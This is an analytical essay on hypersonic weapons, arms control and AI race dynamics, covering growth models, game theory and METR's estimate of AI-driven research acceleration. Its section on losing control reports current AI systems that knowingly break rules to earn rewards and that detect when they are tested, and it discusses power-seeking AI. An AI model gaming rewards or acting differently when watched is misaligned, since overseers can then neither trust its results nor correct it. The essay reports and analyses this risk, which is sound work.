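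China's fear is closer to this second case. Chinese planners worry that American hypersonic missiles could destroy much of their nuclear force and its command system, and that missile defences could then stop most of what was left. Long-range gliders would help the surviving force get through. Medium-range gliders are instead meant to threaten American bases and ships in the western Pacific despite the defences around them.

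American policy has given Russia and China more reason to worry about missile defences. In 2022 the Pentagon said it relied on nuclear deterrence, rather than defences, to counter Russia's long-range missiles. In January 2025 an executive order called for a shield against attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a project now known as Golden Dome. Experts disagree about whether it can work, but Russia and China cannot assume it will fail, because the weapons they choose will serve for decades.

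The United States wants conventional gliders mainly to destroy air-defence sites so that slower aircraft and missiles can follow. It also wanted to match its rivals. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, told the Senate in 2018 that the country had no systems that could threaten China and Russia "in a corresponding manner". But parity in types of weapon is a poor measure of what each side could do to the other. Tracy and Wright argue that the Pentagon tends to pursue any class of weapon that a rival has or that brings in money. They also argue that its officials exaggerated what gliders could do. One defence official replied that Russia and China have their own data and also invest heavily. Their investment is some evidence that the weapons are useful, but Russian and Chinese officials may have the same incentives.

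### The missiles in late 2026

| Missile | Type | Range | Warhead | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard (Russia) | Glider | Intercontinental | Nuclear | On duty since December 2019 |
| DF-17 (China) | Glider | 1,500–2,000 km | Conventional, possibly also nuclear | Deployed since about 2020 |
| Dark Eagle (United States) | Glider | About 2,800 km | Conventional | First battery fielded in 2026 |
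| Oreshnik (Russia) | Ballistic | About 3,500 km | Nuclear or conventional | Used against Ukraine |

Dark Eagle, the U.S. Army's long-range hypersonic missile, arrived three years late. Two test flights failed, in 2021 and 2022, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) lists further production delays. A battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles. In March 2026, Pentagon testers said they would not have enough data to judge the missile's effectiveness in combat until early 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). By the end of April, American officers had nevertheless asked to send it to the Middle East for possible use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026). In November, the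 general in charge called the first battery "fully fielded", according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*.

Oreshnik is hypersonic only in the sense that all long-range ballistic missiles are. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) describes it as the first two stages of an intercontinental missile, with up to six nuclear warheads or containers of inert darts. Russia first fired one, with 36 darts, at a factory in Dnipro in November 2024. By September 2026 it had used the missile against Ukraine three times (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). That month Ukrainian military intelligence said units of an Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus (Terajima, 2026, *Units of Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). The missile's accuracy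 is doubtful. *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) describes a leaked factory letter suggesting a guidance fault may send it tens of kilometres off target.

### What Ukraine has shown about interception

Putin had promoted another Russian missile, Kinzhal, as impossible to stop. In May 2023 an American-made Patriot air-defence battery shot one down near Kyiv, and the Pentagon confirmed it. In 2025, however, the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russian ballistic missiles had begun to change course in flight and that Patriot crews were struggling to hit them consistently.

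We can learn little about gliders from these results, because Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, with some ability to manoeuvre. Russia has also fired Zircon, a hypersonic cruise missile, but has not used a glide vehicle in Ukraine. Oreshnik poses a different problem from a glider because it spends much of its flight in space. Ukraine is testing interceptors that work there, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tests Space-Interceptor Weapons to Stop Russia's Oreshnik Missiles*, but they could not reach a glider, which flies too low.

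Ukraine's experience does fit a later analysis of gliders, *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023), which found that a glider has to stay fast to evade the best current defences within the atmosphere, even though drag slows it throughout the flight. James Acton, a physicist whom Sayler quotes, thinks the United States could plausibly adapt its THAAD interceptors to stop gliders. But each battery protects only a small area, so the United States couldn't afford enough of them to defend the whole country. Defences may therefore be able to stop a few gliders aimed at a few bases, but not a large attack on a whole country.

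### Little change between large nuclear forces

In the earlier missile example, each side had 480 warheads at sea. All of them would survive an attack by gliders, as they would one by ballistic missiles, because a glider cannot find a submarine. Gliders would not give leaders less time to decide either, because a ballistic missile on a flatter path arrives sooner.

Avangard may even make a first strike on silos harder. An SS-19 missile could carry six ordinary warheads but reportedly carries only one Avangard. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the missile could destroy 4.8 silos on average with six ordinary warheads, but only 0.8 with one Avangard. Some American analysts worry that Russia could use Avangard to strike critical targets quickly at the start of a war, but Russia already has hundreds of missiles that could do this. Avangard would threaten silos more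 if Russia moved it to the newer Sarmat missile, which could reportedly carry at least three.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) calls the technology "evolutionary—not revolutionary". Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, likewise thinks hypersonic weapons do little to change the strategic balance. Other analysts point out that large salvos of ordinary missiles can already overwhelm American defences. These arguments are convincing for the United States and Russia, but less so for China, which has a smaller nuclear force and must also consider conventional strikes on that force. Even so, three Dark Eagle batteries would have 24 missiles, far too few to disarm China, which has about 620 warheads.

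### Less warning in a regional war

The effect on bases, ships and command posts is larger. Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar at sea level cannot detect a glider at an altitude of 30 kilometres until it is about 620 kilometres away. At 2 kilometres per second, the glider would arrive about five minutes later. A ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres climbs to nearly 400 kilometres, where the same radar could detect it for most of its flight. Satellites would detect both launches, but the base could not determine from satellite data whether it was the glider's target.

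Gliders also fly too low for interceptors that work in space and, until their final dive, too high for Patriot.

The effect of hypersonic missiles depends on which weapons a country already faced. American bases in Japan have long been within minutes of Chinese ballistic missiles, so gliders mainly make an attack there harder to intercept. A Chinese command post that once had two hours' warning of an American bomber or cruise missile may now have ten minutes. Other missiles can achieve this too. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2023 that ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads would probably survive as well as gliders, unless they met highly effective long-range defences, and that gliders could cost a third more.

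If both sides can destroy important targets this quickly, each has more reason to shoot first. In the earlier war model, the side that struck first had a 52 per cent chance of winning and the other side had 48 per cent, which left 6 per cent of the stakes to bargain over. If fast missiles changed those chances to 54 and 46 per cent, only 2 per cent would be left. Nobody has measured the real effect, but the example shows how a small increase in the advantage of striking first can remove much of the room for a deal.

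A defender may also be unable to tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear. The Pentagon expects China's longer-range DF-27 to come in nuclear and conventional versions, possibly with a glider, and Oreshnik can carry either kind of warhead. The United States says its gliders are all conventional. But US Strategic Command, which also runs the country's nuclear forces, decides on the use of Dark Eagle, and this is unlikely to reassure a Chinese officer watching a launch. A United Nations report also warned that a state might regard a glider as a strategic weapon, and respond accordingly, even if it knew the glider was conventional and the attacker did not see it as strategic.

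### Why there are no limits

The three countries have similar weapons for different purposes. Russia wants its gliders to get past missile defences. China wants the same, and also wants to hold off the US Navy. The United States wants to break through air defences. A ban on nuclear gliders would not require the United States to give up anything, and a ban on medium-range gliders would not cover Russia's Avangard. Until 2026, the United States also had no hypersonic missile in service that it could offer to give up in negotiations.

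Hypersonic missiles also have no common unit that a treaty could count. The naval powers could use tonnage in 1922 because they all had battleships. One Avangard can destroy a city and one Dark Eagle can destroy a radar, so equal numbers would not mean equal forces. New START avoided this problem by limiting Avangard through the SS-19 missile that carried it, although the treaty did not cover weapons that flew a ballistic path for less than half their flight. During the negotiations, Russia had suggested that gliders might be "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" that the two sides would have to discuss. The United States, then developing the HTV-2, rejected this. The treaty never applied to DF-17 or Dark Eagle, and since it expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited Avangard either.

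Missile defence is probably the hardest obstacle to limiting long-range gliders. Russia and China see their gliders as an answer to American defences and may refuse to limit the gliders unless the United States limits its defences too. The United States is instead expanding its defences with Golden Dome.

Some analysts have proposed a ban on flight tests. Other countries could check compliance from outside, as they could have done with a ban on testing multiple warheads in 1970. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, objected that no clear technical line separates hypersonic missiles from other conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. A country that gave up gliders could put manoeuvring warheads on ballistic missiles instead. All three countries have now tested gliders successfully, so a ban could slow improvements but could not stop any of them from having the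 weapon.

Confidence-building measures look more achievable. These are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Proposals include giving notice of tests and launching hypersonic missiles from separate, recognisable sites. One such step worked in November 2024, when Russia warned the United States through an existing nuclear hotline about half an hour before it fired its first Oreshnik missile at Dnipro.

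## Does a lead in AI grow until rivals cannot catch up?

A late start did not prevent the United States from fielding its first hypersonic missile, years after Russia and China fielded theirs. Starting late in AI may matter more, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

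In the loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system might improve the software tools it uses, the way developers train its successor, or the chips it runs on. One round can take seconds for software tools, months for training and decades for a new way of making chips (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

### What happens to a six-month lead

Let C be a country's AI capability, and suppose it grows at the rate

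dC/dt = gC^a

Here g sets the overall speed of growth, and a sets how strongly present capability accelerates it. The table shows the leader's capability divided by the rival's, assuming the rival follows the same path six months behind.

| Value of a | Early | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 (12 months after the leader starts) | 1.8 (24 months) | 1.2 (60 months) |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
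| 2 | 1.25 (24 months before the limit) | 2 (6 months before) | 3 (3 months before) |

If a is below 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's shrinks towards 1, although the absolute gap keeps growing if a is between 0 and 1. If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The table uses an assumed doubling time of six months for this case, so the leader always has twice the rival's capability. If a is above 1, the ratio widens. With a at 2, the equation gives infinite capability at a fixed date, labelled "limit" in the table. A leader s months before that date is ahead by a factor of 1 + 6/s.

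Ord shows how to work out a from economists' models of research. Suppose C measures how efficiently AI systems use chips, so that doubling C doubles the number of AI researchers a country can run on the same chips. Twice as many researchers will not make twice as much progress, because some will duplicate each other's work, so progress rises with their number to a power λ of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, which lowers the exponent by β, so a = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6, a is 1.2 when β is 0.4 but only 0.8 when β is 0.8. A lead therefore widens if λ is greater than β, meaning that extra researchers add more to progress than the growing difficulty of research takes away.

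The example also assumes that both countries have the same number of chips. If the rival has half as many and λ is 0.6, its capability grows about two thirds as fast as the leader's would from the same level. Even if a is 1, the leader's advantage would then rise from a factor of 2 to about 5 in two years.

### Why growth cannot reach the limit

For capability to become infinite by a fixed date, an infinite number of improvements would have to happen before then. The equation allows this because each improvement feeds back instantly, but in practice developers have to train a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. He shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum, capability can grow faster than exponentially but cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

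He illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computers would become infinitely fast after four years. But if a new generation of computers always takes at least three months, the first four doublings would take 45 months and speed would then double every three months, which is very fast but still exponential.

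In this example, a rival six months behind would at first trail by a factor of about 1.2. Once doublings took three months, it would trail by a factor of 4, and the ratio would stop growing. Ord thinks growth would also level off eventually, because of physical limits or a lack of training data. If both countries faced the same ceiling, the rival would then catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent that.

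None of these ratios translates directly into military power. Ord points out that the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. If one country scores twice as high as its rival on some index, the rival may still be able to counter anything that country can do.

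### When cheating might win for good

Many arguments for racing rest on the fear that a lead will become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Rivals could then no longer punish the leader for breaking an agreement, and cooperation in the repeated game depends on the threat of punishment.

Suppose again that each state gets a payoff of 3 per period under mutual restraint, 5 when it cheats on a rival that holds back, and 1 in a race. The rival notices cheating after one period, and a payoff next period counts for 0.9 of the same payoff now. This time, however, cheating has a probability q of making the cheater a permanent winner, with a payoff of 10 in every later period. If cheating doesn't produce a permanent winner, both sides race forever.

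Restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total. Cheating is worth 5 in the first period plus 9 times the average payoff afterwards:

5 + 9 × [10q + (1 − q)] = 14 + 81q

Cheating is therefore better once q exceeds about 0.2. If the rival took two periods to respond, the threshold would fall to 0.17, and the longer head start would probably raise q as well. Patience does much less to prevent cheating than in the original game. Even a state that valued the future as highly as the present would cheat if q were above 0.22, because it would keep the prize for ever.

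Compounding can also cause the sudden shift in power that makes preventive attack tempting. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined AI capability, and a is 2. Between 24 and 21 months before the limit, the leader's chance rises by less than one percentage point. Between three months and one month before the limit, it rises from 75 to 87.5 per cent, which is more than the ten-point shift that ruled out peace in the earlier example. A rival that expected this would have reason to act much sooner. But equating the chance of winning with the share of AI capability greatly exaggerates the military value of AI, since armies also need weapons and fuel.

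### Would a shared catastrophe stop the race?

An AI system that its makers could not control might harm every country, including the one that built it. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026) that a larger potential disaster would not make states more cautious.

In his model, two states can each deploy an extremely capable AI system. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the state gains a prize V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a disaster of size D. The two payoffs are

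Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect which it prefers. Each state prefers to lead whenever the prize, V, is greater than I/π. If I is 10 and π is 0.8, that means any prize above 12.5, whatever the size of the disaster, D. But deploying the system is better than nobody deploying it only when the prize is above 37.5 if D is 100, or above 262.5 if D is 1,000. Between 12.5 and the higher threshold, states race even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody deployed the system. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

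He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that holds back can expect to survive if its rival does too. A first strike therefore becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive.

The prospect of a larger disaster can speed up the race if a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent. With D at 100, it would deploy first for any prize above 6.25, instead of 12.5, because it also expects that doing so would lower the risk for everyone. By the same algebra, a state that thinks its rival's system is safer would be more cautious, though few governments are likely to believe that.

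Tan's result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other deploys an equally risky system anyway. His model also assumes that more time for safety research raises π, so both states would face less risk if both waited. He contrasts his model with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from an unsafe system exceeds the advantage of moving first. The RAND model covers the decision to start a race, while Tan's assumes the race is already under way. Fear of disaster can therefore support an agreement while each state believes the other will keep it, but it gives little protection once either expects the other to go ahead.

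The threshold for deploying first also depends on the size of the prize. In the example, it would rise from 12.5 to about 31 if the follower could expect 30 per cent of V.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most detailed public evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

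According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

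METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Tasks with clear answers are also easier to measure, and perhaps easier to improve on, than open-ended research.

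Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need computing power of their own, separate from the final training of a model. As AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more computing for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

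(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Doubling research labour alone then increases progress by only 46 per cent, and doubling progress this way takes about 3.5 times as much labour. This is probably the most important objection to METR's estimate, because it implies that a leader needs more chips as well as better AI to keep accelerating.

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to AI agents, which are systems that work with little supervision. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed 46 per cent of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software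 that runs finished models.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the rise may partly reflect better choices. But they may also have delegated harder work as the agents improved, in which case the figures understate the gain. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks. If agents made half of a project ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would still take 55 per cent as long as before. Even infinitely fast agents could not get it below 50 per cent.

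Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Ord notes that the longest tasks in METR's best-known test would take a person 16 hours, so the test cannot measure abilities much beyond that.

There is quite strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much less on whether the acceleration will continue. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought the company had already crossed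 it.

A single doubling of pace is not enough to determine the value of a. It is consistent with a value above 1, but more staff or more computing for experiments could have caused part of the speedup. Ord also warns that a temporary rise in growth rates does not show that capability is heading for a vertical limit.

A lasting doubling of pace would matter even if the pace never rose again. Suppose a leader doubles its pace for a year while a rival six months behind keeps the old pace. The leader ends the year ahead by 18 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival also doubles its pace once it reaches the leader's starting point, the gap at the end of the year is 12 months of progress at the old pace, though the rival is still only six months behind in time.

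### What keeps rivals close

A rival does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work, might not gain a decisive advantage. If capability grows in many small steps, being one step ahead may not be enough. For example, a country with AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

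Imitation makes it harder for a leader to open a large gap. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. If each further advance takes more computing and data than the last, a rival also needs fewer resources to follow than the leader needs to move ahead.

Theft could be even faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. On a five-level scale of security, most companies are thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would keep out a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. AI might also help companies find and fix their security flaws.

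Theft limits how many months a rival can fall behind, but even a short delay can leave the rival far less capable if growth is fast. Suppose a rival steals the leader's newest model every three months, so it is never more than three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is at most about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader can be up to 8 times as capable.

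Chips also slow the loop, because AI can redesign software in days but a new chip factory takes years to build. If a chip shortage soon limits the gains from better software, the leader's progress slows and a rival with similar hardware can catch up. But if the leader controls most of the chips, the shortage hurts the rival more.

Armed forces also take time to turn technology into strength. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, doubt that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. A military needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Dark Eagle, a single type of missile, reached its first battery three years late. AI could shorten design work considerably, but a country would still have to build the factories,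 test the weapons and train the crews. Software is an exception, because a country can copy a finished model onto thousands of machines at once. A sudden lead would therefore probably affect cyber operations well before it affected armies.

### Could a large AI lead defeat a nuclear force?

A rival whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can resist domination without matching the leader's AI. To overcome this deterrent, the leader would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, disable its command system, or build an almost perfect missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect AI to make this possible. It also cites James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them.

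In the earlier example, each side had ten submarines with 48 warheads apiece. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine. If those chances were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived. At 99 per cent, the chance would be about 10 per cent, which is still a frightening risk because one submarine could destroy dozens of cities. But the chances might not be independent, since a new sensor that made the oceans transparent could expose all ten submarines together. A good missile defence might then stop the few warheads that got through.

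Nuclear forces therefore make a decisive advantage much harder to achieve, though nobody can rule one out because the technology does not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues add that even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make a state quicker to launch in a crisis. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI research that seemed harmless, but think either might risk nuclear war if it saw the other's AI improving explosively.

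### The winner may lose control

A state gains nothing from a decisive advantage if its own AI system escapes its control. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the third risk of an AI race, after being overtaken and starting a war, and the only one absent from earlier arms races. A system trained to pursue one goal may learn another, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. They point to current systems that knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training, and others that can often tell when they are being tested. It is uncertain how serious the danger would be with far more capable systems. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

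Both a race and an intelligence explosion would leave less time to solve these problems. So the faster growth that could give a state a decisive advantage would also make that state more likely to lose control of the system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this to revise the usual argument for racing, which treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows a state's own payoffs, with their changes.

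| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

The paper assigns a lower payoff to a mutual race because of the added risk of catastrophe, and a lower payoff to racing alone because a decisive advantage is doubtful. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

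The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. The case for holding back becomes stronger if the risk of losing control also counts against racing alone. If that risk lowered the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2.5, holding back would be the better choice as long as the chance of the rival racing was below one in three.

The same risk can restore restraint in the repeated game. Suppose a permanent winner has an even chance of losing control of its system, after which both states get nothing. The prize is then worth 5 per period instead of 10, and restraint holds until q reaches 0.44. If both states instead lost 10 per period after a loss of control, the prize would be worth nothing and cheating would never be worthwhile. The risk restores restraint only if leaders take it seriously, and Rendall and colleagues think many will dismiss it as science fiction until they see clear evidence.

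Some supporters of racing accept the danger but see it as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. In the growth model, a leader six months ahead can pause for only six months before its rival draws level, whether its capability is 1.25 times the rival's or three times. If the rival has stolen a recent copy of the leader's AI model, the pause has to be shorter.

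## Can limits on AI be checked when civilians use the same technology?

A government that plans to pause for as long as its lead in AI lasts has to know how far behind its rival is. The easiest evidence to find is companies' published scores on standard tests, but these can be badly misleading because a company may have a stronger model that it has not released. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a rival that judged American AI by the products on general sale would have underestimated it.

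A model can also do much better when its user pays for more computing on each problem. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in ten, and the user can check whether an answer is right. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 will be right 88 per cent of the time. A government could easily afford 20 attempts, but a published score based on single attempts would still be 10 per cent.

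### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 show the harm a mistaken estimate can do. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had very few photographs of launch sites, so they relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet industry could build. In August 1958 they concluded that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the feared Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

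By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. But Kennedy had already asked Congress in March to pay for more missile submarines and to double the capacity for making Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union had tried to look stronger than it was, and its rival was now pulling far ahead. Falling behind was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. The earlier, higher estimate made the American build-up much easier to justify, but it does not explain all of it, since both missile programmes began before Kennedy took office.

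British politicians made a similar mistake in the naval scare of 1909, when they assumed Germany would build battleships as fast as it could. Judging a country's AI by its data centres carries the same risk, because the number of chips shows how large a model the country could train, but not whether it has trained one or how good the result was.

### What an outsider can see

Even so, chips leave more evidence than software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

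Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Cooling equipment is the best clue. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, fits into 2,000 square metres but draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a small building stands out. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

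All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, which would be conspicuous on a public grid. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a determined state could power a secret site itself. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If that continues, a 10-megawatt building that holds the equivalent of 10,000 H100s today could hold the equivalent of about 41,000 in three years.

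### Why some dual-use weapons have treaties

A treaty needs more than an estimate, because inspectors have to tell forbidden work from permitted work, and with AI both may happen in the same building. But states have limited many military technologies, even though almost all of them have some civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain which ones get limited.

They start with distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They judge it by how the technology looks, whether its military and civilian versions are developed the same way, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. The harder the two are to tell apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had some 7,000 factories to check and had to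 distinguish machines for making weapons from machines for general use. One firm disguised its artillery production as railway work.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on the range of uses and on how cheap each additional unit is. An inspection reveals more when the technology is more widely used. An inspector who visits a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones also sees how the country builds its other drones, including commercial designs that a competitor would like to copy. High integration, like low distinguishability, therefore worsens the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described between detecting violations and exposing secrets.

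The table shows the four combinations, with the number of cases Vaynman and Volpe found of each.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: satellites could check the limits (2 cases) | Warships: treaties without inspectors (16 cases) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: inspectors visit civilian plants (6 cases) | Spacecraft after 1970: no ban on anti-satellite weapons (5 cases) |

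When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft and its missiles with the same boosters from similar pads. The United States asked to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the United States could tell missiles from space rockets without inspectors, because missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres.

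Uranium enrichment for power stations never became easier to distinguish from enrichment for bombs, because the same plant can do both. But inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's army or the rest of its industry. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not expect wider military damage. States accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

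Limits on anti-satellite weapons were hard to verify, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In talks in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a good way to prove it was harmless. Inspections raised a second problem, because both countries' armed forces by then relied on satellites for navigation, communication and targeting. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose sensitive information and create "an unacceptable risk". Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

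Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since about 1760. They used a published codebook to score each as high or low on both properties. Some technologies changed over time, so there were 29 cases in total. The five in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and spacecraft since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology led to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no means of verification and did not stop the secret Soviet programme.

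The pattern is striking but rests on only five cases, and hardly any government has wanted to ban motor vehicles. The Reagan administration also hoped to put missile defences in space, so it had a reason to reject a ban even if it could have checked compliance. The rocket case also has two good explanations. Coe and Vaynman credited better satellites for the 1972 missile agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets, and both developments had happened by then.

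### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe think their theory applies to AI, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses it to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But AI is not one of the 24 technologies in their data set, which leaves out components and machinery that are not weapons themselves, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. An appendix gives both a quick score of low distinguishability and high integration. The prediction about AI therefore extends a theory of weapons to the equipment that makes weapons more effective.

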